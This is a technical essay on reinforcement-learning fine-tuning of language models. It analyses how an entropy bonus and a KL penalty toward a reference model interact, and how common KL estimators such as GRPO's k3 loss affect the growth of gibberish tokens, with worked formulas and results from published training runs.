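
The bonus's push and the penalty's push both grow until junk has about half of the probability, but the penalty's grows faster. Per unit of coefficient, the penalty's push is 29% as strong as the bonus's when junk has 1% of the probability and 80% as strong when junk has half. With $\alpha = \beta/9$, the penalty's push is stronger in every row, and the junk share settles at 0.08%.

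Unlike the reward gradient, this counterweight doesn't depend on sampling a particular junk token, because the exact KL divergence covers the entire vocabulary. The next section discusses whether training code actually computes the exact divergence.

### What text looks like above temperature 1

Without reward, the optimum for a single position is the reference model at a higher temperature, so ordinary sampling experiments give some idea of how it behaves. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without sampling new ones. At temperature 1.4 ($\alpha = 0.4\beta$), the model's two-sentence stories contained many non-words, and one switched to what looks like program code. At temperature 1.2 ($\alpha = 0.2\beta$), a similar model did poorly in nearly all their evaluations on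 mathematics problems.

These models had already gone through preference training, so they are not the formula's reference model. The temperatures are also sampling settings, and a training run may stop well before its optimum. Even so, the results fit the table, since quality falls off somewhere between a fifth and a half of $\beta$.

The reward can reduce noise further, but only if the noise lowers the expected reward. In the formula for the optimum, a token that lowers the expected reward by $\Delta$ has its odds multiplied by $\exp(-\Delta/(\alpha+\beta))$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in DeepSeekMath, and $\alpha = \beta/9$, a stray token that reduces the chance of a right answer from 1 to 0 has $\Delta = 1$ and a factor of about one in six billion. But a model can often recover from a stray token. If the token lowers the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, the factor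 is 0.80, and the noise share in the first example falls only from 3.9% to 3.1%.

### Noise that the reference model accepts

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that noise is very unlikely under the reference model. That is safe to assume for a Cyrillic fragment in the middle of an English derivation, but the assumption fails in at least three situations.

Some contexts call for arbitrary text. After "a random seed such as", or inside a list of test data or an invented account number, any digit is about as good as any other, so a good reference model gives each a probability near 0.1. A policy that does the same incurs no KL penalty at that position and has an entropy of $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats, nearly six times the 0.4 nats used earlier as a typical average. The reference model can't be expected to assign these digits a lower probability, since it would then be a worse model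 of the text, and it can't assign them a much higher one either. A model's log-probabilities determine how far it can compress data, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) includes random data as a baseline that no compressor should be able to shrink. Restricting noise to random digits therefore lowers its minimum average negative log-probability to 2.30 nats per digit, from 11.51 per token for tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000.

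Garbled context is a second problem, because the penalty compares the policy with the reference model given the same preceding text, and after a few junk tokens the reference model may itself spread its probability over many tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured how entropy changes as pretrained models generate text, without reinforcement learning. Models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples per dataset. Their entropy per token rose as they generated, while their average loss on human-written continuations stayed flat or fell slightly.

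Cao and colleagues' explanation resembles the chain reaction that Jiang and colleagues suggested. Cao and colleagues formalize it in a toy model in which any token seen only once in training switches the generator to a high-entropy distribution. The toy model predicts that larger training sets help very little on ordinary prose and moderately on code, which roughly matches the measurements. This supports the explanation, though they didn't test it directly by inserting single junk tokens. It also means that choosing a larger reference model does little for prose.

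Cao and colleagues also print samples from Qwen2.5-14B, sorted by entropy. Three excerpts with entropies between 4.9 and 7.6 nats per token are incoherent, and the one at 7.6 is a string of word fragments, symbols and markup. At 7.6 nats, the typical sampled token has a probability of about 1 in 2,000, which is low for ordinary text but 5,000 times the $10^{-7}$ of each noise token in the worked example. If a policy continues such a string exactly as the reference model would, it incurs no KL penalty there, and its entropy bonus is nineteen times what it would be at 0.4 nats.

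So the penalty mainly discourages the model from starting to produce garbled text. The first junk token after clean text incurs a large penalty, but once the text is garbled, the penalty for more junk may be small. A reference model taken after instruction tuning may be safer here, because Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually lowers entropy. The Llama 3 models appeared to be an exception, which the researchers suspect was due to a tokenizer problem.

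The penalty barely limits repetition, a third kind of degenerate text. The three low-entropy excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B, all below 1 nat per token, are either repetitive or copied from training data. One, at 0.55 nats per token, is a numbered list of tropical storms.

A reference model with induction heads gives a random string a low probability the first time it appears and a much higher one when it repeats. Transformers contain these heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes how two attention heads together do this, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) looks for heads that copy lists of random tokens in Llama, OLMo and Pythia models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters.

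Repeated text also has low entropy, so the bonus does not encourage it. However, the penalty does not prevent it if something else, such as a reward that favors long responses, pushes the policy toward it. Low KL divergence therefore does not prove that a model is writing sensibly.

### Whole responses: when rare kinds of text win by number

The derivation of the optimum works equally well if $a$ stands for an entire response instead of a single token. The entropy of a response is the expected sum of the token entropies along it, and the same holds for the KL divergence. So an objective that sums both terms over positions, and gives each token full credit for everything that follows, has the optimum

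$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\gamma\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big).$$

This changes which noise gets through. Consider a class of $N$ equally likely responses with a total reference probability of $m$. Each response has the probability $m/N$, so if the reward is the same for all of them, the weight of the whole class is proportional to

$$N\,(m/N)^\gamma = m^\gamma N^{1-\gamma}.$$

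A class can be rare under the reference model and still dominate if it has enough members. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, which corresponds to $\alpha = \beta/9$. Suppose that the reference model gives a run of random digits in place of an answer a probability of $10^{-12}$, and that it almost always gives one of $10^{20}$ ordinary answers:

| Class of responses | Number $N$ | Reference probability $m$ | Weight $m^{0.9}N^{0.1}$ |
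|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | $10^{20}$ | about 1 | $10^{2}$ |
| 100 random digits | $10^{100}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-0.8}$ |
| 200 random digits | $10^{200}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{9.2}$ |
| 400 random digits | $10^{400}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{29.2}$ |

With 100 digits, the class of digit strings has less than 1% of the total weight, but with 200 it outweighs the ordinary answers by more than ten million to one, even though each digit string is far less likely than each ordinary answer. These figures come from the formula for the optimum, not from a training run.

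The penalty for entering the class applies once, while every further digit multiplies the number of members by ten. The two classes have equal weight at $20 + 12\beta/\alpha$ digits, which is 128 digits for $\alpha = \beta/9$ and 1,220 for $\alpha = \beta/100$. Lowering $\alpha/\beta$ therefore moves the crossover to longer strings but doesn't remove it. The number of ordinary answers also grows with length, but this has little effect here. If ordinary text has 0.4 nats of entropy per token and both classes have the same length, the crossover for $\alpha = \beta/9$ is about 131 digits.

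The table assumes that the reference model keeps producing digits once it starts. If it has some chance of returning to normal text after each digit, $m$ shrinks with length. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight of the digit class still grows as long as the chance of another digit stays above 77%.

For a single token, the effect looks like a reward for opening up later choices. Cao and colleagues derive an approximation for temperatures close to 1, which in the present notation is

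$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s) \approx \gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + (1-\gamma)\,H_{\text{future}}(s,a) + \text{constant},$$

where $H_{\text{future}}$ is the entropy of the rest of the response under the reference model. They use it to lower entropy, at temperatures below 1, where tokens that lead to confusion lose probability. Above 1 the sign reverses. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a token that leads to 100 extra nats of later entropy gains a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over what sampling token by token at the same temperature would give it.

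Most training recipes don't assign credit in this way. Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, point out that the entropy term in PPO acts only on the current step, and they contrast it with an update that passes the KL cost of later tokens back to earlier ones. With PPO's term, a policy has no direct incentive to start a run of digits for the entropy that follows, though a sampled junk token can still lead to many more. Averaging the bonus over tokens also removes part of the advantage of long noise, since an extra digit raises the average only if it has more entropy than the rest of the response.

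An experiment by Slocum and colleagues seems to contradict the whole-response argument. They trained models with separate coefficients for entropy and for closeness to the reference model, which amounts to setting a temperature for entire responses. At temperatures up to 11 ($\alpha = 10\beta$), the output never became mostly nonsense. They note that tempering whole responses preserves their order of probability, so the best response remains the most likely one. That is true of individual responses, but the digit strings in the table above have more total probability than the ordinary answers, even though each string is far less likely than any ordinary answer.

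The training method better explains the stability at temperature 11. The loss, like that of DPO, compares pairs of responses from a fixed dataset. It has no term for strings outside the dataset, so it does not directly raise the probability of gibberish, and the trained model need not come near the theoretical optimum. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, samples from the current policy and applies the entropy bonus to those samples. The stability is therefore encouraging for preference training but weak evidence about an entropy bonus in reinforcement learning.

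The task reward is the main thing that keeps the policy from writing random digits instead of an answer. With $\beta = 0.04$, $\alpha = \beta/9$ and both terms summed over the response, a reward of 1 multiplies the weight of a right answer by $e^{22.5}$, or about 5.9 billion. If right answers make up a quarter of the weight of ordinary answers, responses of 200 random digits together get about 1% of the probability. With 250 digits, they would get 99.9%. On a prompt that the policy never solves, there are no right answers for the reward to favor, so it doesn't hold back the digits.

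Noise inside a right answer meets no such resistance. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to agents built on language models, shows that with a KL penalty alone, outcomes with equal reward keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Adding an entropy bonus raises those proportions to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a clean solution and to one with 200 random digits in the middle. The reward therefore doesn't affect how often the trained model writes noisy solutions relative to clean ones, which depends only on the reference probability of each variant and the number of variants.

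## Does the KL term in common training code supply this limit?

The KL term in common training code often doesn't supply this limit. The calculations so far used the exact reverse KL, but most training code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. The version that GRPO made common follows the gradient of the forward KL, which limits the growth of junk tokens much less. In the 100,000-token example with $\alpha = \beta/9$, switching to the forward KL raises the noise share at the optimum from 3.9% to 19.6%. Corrected versions exist, and DeepSeek-V3.2 uses one.

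### Estimating a divergence from one token

Instead of summing over the whole vocabulary, most code looks only at the token $a$ that the policy sampled at a position and compares its probability under the two models. Let $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. The usual estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

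For tokens drawn from the policy, $k_1$ averages to the reverse KL by definition. The ratio $w$ averages to 1, so $k_3$ has the same average. $k_2$ approximates the reverse KL well only when the two models are close.

In the earlier three-token example, after 0.1 of probability has moved to "qx", $k_1$ is −0.18 for "blue", 0 for "grey" and 4.62 for "qx", while $k_3$ is 0.02, 0 and 3.63. Both average 0.375 nats, but $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces GRPO's choice of $k_3$ to these properties and calls it a mistake, because training uses the estimate's gradient, not its value.

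### Reward or loss

Training code can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. PPO-style training on human preferences subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward without differentiating it, so the policy gradient makes responses with a high estimate less likely. GRPO adds $\beta k_3$ to the loss and differentiates it to find the parameter change that lowers it.

In general, neither placement gives the whole gradient. The average estimate depends on the parameters through the probabilities in the formula and also through which tokens the policy samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write this as

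$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Putting the KL penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, and putting it in the reward supplies only the second. If the samples come from the current policy, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a) = 0$, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

When $k_1$ is used as a loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The remaining term, $\nabla\log\pi$, averages to zero, so the loss doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model. When $k_1$ is in the reward, the gradient omits only that $\nabla\log\pi$ term, so it is still correct on average.

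With $k_3$ as a loss, each token gets the weight $1 - w$, and the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a)\Big] = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". The estimator's value is correct on average, but its gradient is that of a different divergence. $k_2$ has a biased value but the correct gradient, as *KDRL* (2025), a paper on distilling reasoning models, also notes.

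The table lists the weight each version puts on $\nabla\log\pi$ for a sampled token. The example is a junk token with $\pi = 10^{-3}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 10^{-10}$.

| Estimator and placement | Weight | Junk token | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 16.1 | reverse KL |
| $k_2$ as a loss | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 16.1 | reverse KL |
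| $k_3$ as a loss | $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ | 1.0 | forward KL |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 1 | 1.0 | zero |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $k_3$ itself | 15.1 | reverse KL minus forward KL |

Of the two correct versions, a penalty in the reward can penalize a token for divergence at all later positions, whereas a loss penalizes each token only for divergence at its own position. Tang and Munos point out that the loss gives only part of the gradient for whole responses.

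### What the forward KL does to gibberish

If the reference probability of the junk token were $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-10}$, its reverse-KL weight would fall from 16.1 to 4.6, while its $k_3$ weight would barely change, to 0.99. When $k_3$ is used as a loss, the weight on a token well above its reference probability hardly depends on how far above it is. Close to the reference model, the two weights nearly agree. For a token whose probability has doubled, the reverse-KL weight is 0.69 and the $k_3$ weight is 0.50.

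The derivative of the forward KL with respect to a token's logit is $\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. The total downward push on the junk logits is therefore $\beta(p - \varepsilon)$, where $p$ is junk's share of the policy's probability and $\varepsilon$ is its share of the reference model's. In the earlier example with one leading token and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this push is $0.10\beta$ when junk has 10% of the probability, compared with $0.63\beta$ under the reverse KL. With $\alpha = \beta/9$, the junk share then settles at about 28% instead of 0.08%.

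The same comparison works for the example with ten sensible tokens. None of the papers reports these figures. They come from setting the derivative of $\alpha H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ to zero, with equal rewards for all tokens. With $k$ sensible and $n$ noise tokens, as before, the condition is

$$p - \varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\Big[\log\frac{n}{k} + \log\frac{1-p}{p}\Big].$$

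For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $n/k = 9{,}999$ and $\alpha/\beta = 1/9$, both sides equal 0.186 at $p = 0.196$. This is the only solution because the objective is concave.

| Entropy coefficient | Noise share, reverse KL | Noise share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $\alpha = \beta/9$ | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| $\alpha = \beta/4$ | 13.8% | 56.2% |
| $\alpha = \beta/2$ | 50.2% | 75.6% |
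| $\alpha = \beta$ | 91.0% | 86.5% |

A cleaner reference model also helps far less under the forward KL. At $\alpha = \beta/9$, lowering the reference's noise from 1% to one in a million cuts the policy's noise share from 3.9% to 0.001% under the reverse KL, but only from 19.6% to 16.8% under the forward KL. The forward KL limits noise mainly by penalizing the policy for taking probability away from sensible tokens, and this penalty is nearly the same however unlikely the junk tokens are under the reference. The penalty also grows without bound as the probability of the sensible tokens approaches zero, which is why the forward KL does slightly better in the last row.

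For the same reason, GRPO's usual term should be better at preventing entropy collapse than at preventing noise. Tang and Munos give the optimum under the forward KL, without an entropy bonus, as $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is at most $1+\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.04$ even a wrong response keeps at least 3.8% of its reference probability. Under the reverse KL with the same $\beta$, the probability of a wrong response falls by a factor of $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, relative to that of a right one.

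### Training runs with different estimators

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared the estimators in training runs of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. The runs used $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the reward or the loss, with four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Each prompt got five responses of up to 1,024 tokens, sampled from the current policy in the main runs.

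In theory, $k_1$ as a loss should behave like no penalty at all, except that it adds some randomness to the updates. With Qwen, it did so at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.1, but training became unstable at 0.3 and 1. With Llama, training was unstable at every value except 0.1. Liu and colleagues saw no such instability when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with $\beta = 0.5$. Their curves with $k_1$ as a loss were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty.

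When the Mila researchers made four updates per batch, every run with $k_1$ as a loss collapsed. They suspect that the outdated samples were responsible, and a short calculation suggests how. For tokens sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the average gradient of the loss is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\nabla\log\pi(a)] = -\beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Descending this loss increases the policy's divergence from the policy that produced the batch. The effect is zero at the first update and grows after that. An ablation in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) is consistent with this. When $k_1$ was used as a loss, the estimated KL fell to negative values and the gradient kept growing. The ablation used diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, so it is only indirect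 evidence about ordinary language models.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse with both models at every $\beta$ tested. The paper attributes this to the estimator's bias and variance. The bias does damage partly because $k_3$ is positive whether the policy gives a token more or less probability than the reference model does. If the policy has cut a token to a tenth of its reference probability, $k_3$ is 6.7, so the penalty makes the token even less likely.

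Training was stable with $k_3$ as a loss, which makes sense because the forward KL is a real divergence with its minimum at the reference model, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's relative gains averaged 6.2% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, they were 15.9% and 3.7%. Runs with either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat $k_3$ as a loss.

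Results conflict on how the form of the KL term affects entropy. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, entropy was lower with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ as a loss, as the optimum formulas suggest. Liu and colleagues compared $k_2$ and $k_3$ as losses and found that $k_2$ gave slightly higher entropy and kept the policy closer to the reference model. The studies differ in their models, coefficients and placement of the KL term, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

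Neither study tested the estimators with an entropy bonus. Liu and colleagues set its coefficient to zero, and the objective in *A Comedy of Estimators* doesn't include one. Both studies show that the choice of estimator affects stability and accuracy, but neither tests the 19.6% in the table. A direct test would compare $k_2$ and $k_3$ as losses, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, and count junk tokens.

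Tang and Munos offer the closest substitute, because they compared a case where the policy and reference model stay close with one where they start far apart. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with $\beta = 0.001$, $k_3$ as a loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards for the same divergence. When they used the KL term to pull an 8-billion-parameter model toward a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while $k_3$ as a loss made little progress. A policy that has slid into gibberish is also far from its reference model, and by then the usual $k_3$ term has already lost most of its relative strength.

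### The missing importance weight

When GRPO makes several updates on one batch, its reward term corrects for the outdated samples with the ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term leaves this ratio out. If several updates raise a junk token's probability from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, the batch still contains the token at its old frequency, so on average the uncorrected KL term counts it at one-hundredth of its current probability. The entropy bonus uses the current probability at every update.

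Their correction multiplies $k_3$ by $\rho$. This also fixes the direction of the KL, provided that the code differentiates through $\rho$:

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3) = \rho\,(k_3 + 1 - w)\,\nabla\log\pi = \rho\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

At the first update $\rho$ equals 1, so multiplying the estimate by it doesn't change the estimate's value, but does change its gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives this case separately. If a programmer treats $\rho$ as a constant, the gradient at the first update is again that of the forward KL.

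Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested RPG (regularized policy gradient) as a whole method, training Qwen3-4B on 13,900 mathematics problems with a context length of 8,000 tokens. After 400 steps, accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition was 33.5% with GRPO, 44.7% with DAPO (a GRPO variant without a KL penalty), 48.3% with a forward-KL version of RPG, and 50.7% with a reverse-KL version. On the 2024 competition, the forward-KL version scored higher, 59.1% to 57.1%, so neither KL direction did better on both competitions.

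The RPG experiments don't isolate the effect of the importance weight either. The RPG runs also used different clipping bounds from GRPO, filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. That last change matters for noise because once the reference model has picked up some junk, the KL penalty for adding more is smaller. The results are good evidence for RPG as a package, but they provide little evidence about how well a fixed reference model limits entropy.

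*A Comedy of Estimators* also reports experiments with outdated samples, in which generation and training ran asynchronously and $\beta = 0.005$. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or uncorrected $k_3$ as a loss. The second option is the usual GRPO term, so that term stabilized training there despite its small coefficient and wrong gradient.

### Corrections in recipes and libraries

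*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company behind GRPO, adopts the weighted estimator $\rho k_3$. The report's stated reason is that $k_3$ as a loss gives very large weights to tokens that are much rarer under the policy than under the reference model. These weights reportedly make updates noisy, which degrades the samples and destabilizes training. For a token with $\pi = 10^{-5}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, the weight is −9,999, whereas the reverse-KL weight is −9.2. The correction also strengthens the penalty on junk, which the report doesn't discuss. The report adds that some domains, such as mathematics, did better with a weak penalty or none, so the better estimator has little or no effect there.

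Libraries offer several ways to get the right gradient, but users generally have to choose them. The "k3+" option in the training library verl reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and notes that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, uses $k_2$ as a loss. In distillation, where a teacher replaces the reference model, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) deliberately uses $k_1$ in the reward.

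Other code may still have the problem. In 2025, Tang and Munos named the libraries TRL and Open Instruct as possibly affected. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert says that Open Instruct applies a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 directly in the loss, but he does not name the estimator. He also lists newer recipes, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that train without a penalty toward a reference model and so have nothing to correct.

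In GRPO, moving $k_1$ into the reward can make the penalty act at full strength however small its coefficient $\beta$ is. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\beta$. This follows from the formula, but the estimator studies didn't measure it. The runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* avoided the problem by using baselines without the division, and a separate KL loss also avoids it.

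Code can also compute the KL term by summing over the vocabulary at each position instead of estimating it from samples. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a paper on training models for less widely spoken languages, recommends this and describes the extra computation as negligible, since training runs the policy on the same text anyway. Liu and colleagues say GPU memory makes full-vocabulary sums infeasible. The sums do require substantial memory. For a 3,072-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000, one model's log-probabilities take about 1.2 gigabytes in single precision. But code can process a response in pieces, so memory doesn't rule the method out.

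Because the policy's probabilities appear explicitly in this sum, differentiating it as a loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient at each position. Like the exact penalty, the sum also pushes directly on every junk token, which even a correct sampled estimate fails to do. If 99,999 junk tokens share 0.01% of the probability, a batch of three million sampled tokens contains only about 300 junk tokens. The penalty then reaches the rest of the junk vocabulary only through parameters shared with those 300, while the entropy bonus pushes on all of it directly.

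## How do the two terms trade off in actual training runs?

In training runs that use both terms, the entropy bonus is often at least as large as the KL penalty. At that ratio, the penalty should barely limit entropy growth from noise, and the published results contain little evidence that it did. Small penalties have worked better against entropy collapse than against this growth. In long runs, the reference model is sometimes also reset, and each reset weakens the penalty's limit on entropy growth from noise.

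### Both terms on a single training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem, with eight responses to each. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.001, and the KL term was GRPO's usual $k_3$ loss.

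They then removed parts of the objective to see which ones mattered. The scores are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME competition. Each score is the highest that any saved checkpoint from the run achieved on that benchmark.

| Reward used | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Weight decay | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 0 | no | 71.8 | 15.4 |
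| yes | 0 | 0.001 | yes | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| yes | 0.001 | 0 | no | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| yes | 0.001 | 0.001 | yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| yes | 0.003 | 0.001 | yes | 73.6 | 15.4 |
| no | 0 | 0.001 | yes | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| no | 0.001 | 0 | no | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| no | 0.001 | 0.001 | yes | 65.4 | 7.1 |

When training includes the reward, the entropy bonus adds about 4 points on MATH500 with or without the KL penalty. Adding the penalty and weight decay together lowers accuracy by at most one point, or five problems out of 500. These accuracy results therefore show no evidence that the penalty weakened the bonus's effect.

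That is roughly what the theory predicts. In the example with ten sensible tokens, $\alpha = \beta$ gives a noise share of 86.5% at the optimum under the forward KL, whose gradient the $k_3$ loss follows. If this run stayed readable, it was mostly because of the reward and the limited length of training.

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, which left most groups of responses with no reward gradient. Entropy and response length rose markedly after about step 1,300. By step 1,860, the model's response to the training problem had become unreadable, mixing a correct solution with word fragments in several languages. Its responses to test problems were still readable, and its MATH500 accuracy was 74%.

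Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, but it also looks like noise inside correct responses. They estimate that accuracy on the training problem stayed slightly below 100% because the bonus caused occasional errors. At 99.5%, about five of the 128 groups in a batch would contain an error, and a lone wrong response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65. So the reward still strongly penalized wrong answers, but it did not penalize junk text around a right answer. The training responses from the run without a bonus would help separate the two explanations.

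The low sampling temperature of 0.6 may explain why the junk took so long to appear. In the ten-token example, a policy with 1% noise produces a noise token only about once in a million draws at that temperature.

### The gain from the entropy bonus alone

The most surprising result in the table is a score of 63.4% on MATH500 from a run with no reward, no penalty and no weight decay. The paper reports this as a gain of 27.4 points over the original model's 36.0%. Because of numerical precision, the initial checkpoint that the training code saved scores 39.6% before any training, and the gain over that checkpoint is about 24 points.

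Tianle Wang repeated the experiment with the original code and, in a blog post from the CityU Miao Lab, reported an increase from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 steps. The effect is smaller in other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 47.8% after 10 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 57.2% after 4.

An entropy bonus contains no information about which answers are right, so something else must explain the gain. Tianle Wang first suspected the evaluation temperature, since models often do better at 0.6 than at 0, but this model did better at 0 at different stages of training. At temperature 0 the model always takes its most likely token, so flattening the distribution can't change the output unless it also changes which token is most likely. The bonus must have done that at some positions.

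Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonus mainly corrected the format of the answers, though they leave a rigorous test to future work. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained the answer box that the evaluation requires, and as many as 40% showed repetition. When they rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, the model scored 65.0%, close to the result with the bonus alone.

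With only the entropy bonus in the objective, the gain was brief, and accuracy soon fell to zero as the output became random. Adding the KL penalty and weight decay raised the best checkpoint's accuracy slightly, to 65.4%, but a best-checkpoint score can't show whether the penalty prevented the later fall or delayed it. The same is true of a run in which the correct answer was replaced with a number the model never guessed. Every reward was then zero, which left only the bonus, the penalty and weight decay, and the best checkpoint scored 64.4%. Runs like this are useful for testing whether the penalty limits noise, since reward doesn't affect the result.

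### A ratio of ten

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their method with PPO and GRPO baselines that used $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, so $\alpha/\beta = 10$. In the ten-token example, that ratio gives a noise share at the optimum of 99.96% under the reverse KL and 98.1% under the forward KL.

The trained models stayed far from the 98.1% noise in the ten-token example, which would mean a KL divergence from the base model of 4.4 nats at every position. After 25 passes over the 7,500 MATH training problems, the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.17 for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 rose from 62.8% to 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO. A third baseline, REBEL, had neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty and ended at similar divergences,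 from 0.098 to 0.124, so most of the movement away from the base model probably came from the reward.

These runs show that training can stop far from the optimum of its own objective, but not that a penalty of 0.0001 prevented an entropy explosion. A reward that lowered entropy faster than the bonus raised it would explain the baselines just as well. Jiang and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ with no penalty and saw entropy fall early in training, while He and colleagues saw it fall on one dataset and rise on another.

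The ratio is also uncertain because it depends on how the code averages each term. The PPO baseline subtracts the KL estimate for the whole response, which is a sum over tokens, from the reward. If the code then averages both the policy loss and the entropy over tokens, both are divided by the same length and the ratio is 10. If it averages only the entropy, a 500-token response has an effective ratio of $10/500 = 0.02$. The formulas in Wang and colleagues have the same problem, since they average entropy over tokens but write the KL term for the whole response. Taken literally, they would make the ratio 0.002 for a 500-token response, but GRPO normally averages both terms, which makes it 1. The penalty would dominate the bonus at a ratio of 0.002 and hardly matter at 1.

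### How a penalty can hold entropy up

The KL penalty lowers the entropy of a noisy policy and raises the entropy of a collapsed one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a theorem that separates the penalty's effect on entropy from the reward's. For one position and a small step of size $\eta$ on the logits, the penalty changes the entropy by about

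$$\eta\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,g(a)\big),$$

where $g(a)$ is the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of token $a$. The covariance tends to be positive when the policy's likely tokens are the ones it has raised above the reference model's probabilities, as happens in a collapse. When it has raised unlikely tokens instead, the covariance tends to be negative.

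The three-token example from the first section shows both cases. The reference model gives "blue", "grey" and "qx" probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, with an entropy of 0.680 nats. The last two columns give the covariance for each direction of the KL:

| Policy (blue, grey, qx) | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed: 0.950, 0.049, 0.001 | 0.203 | +0.034 | +0.099 |
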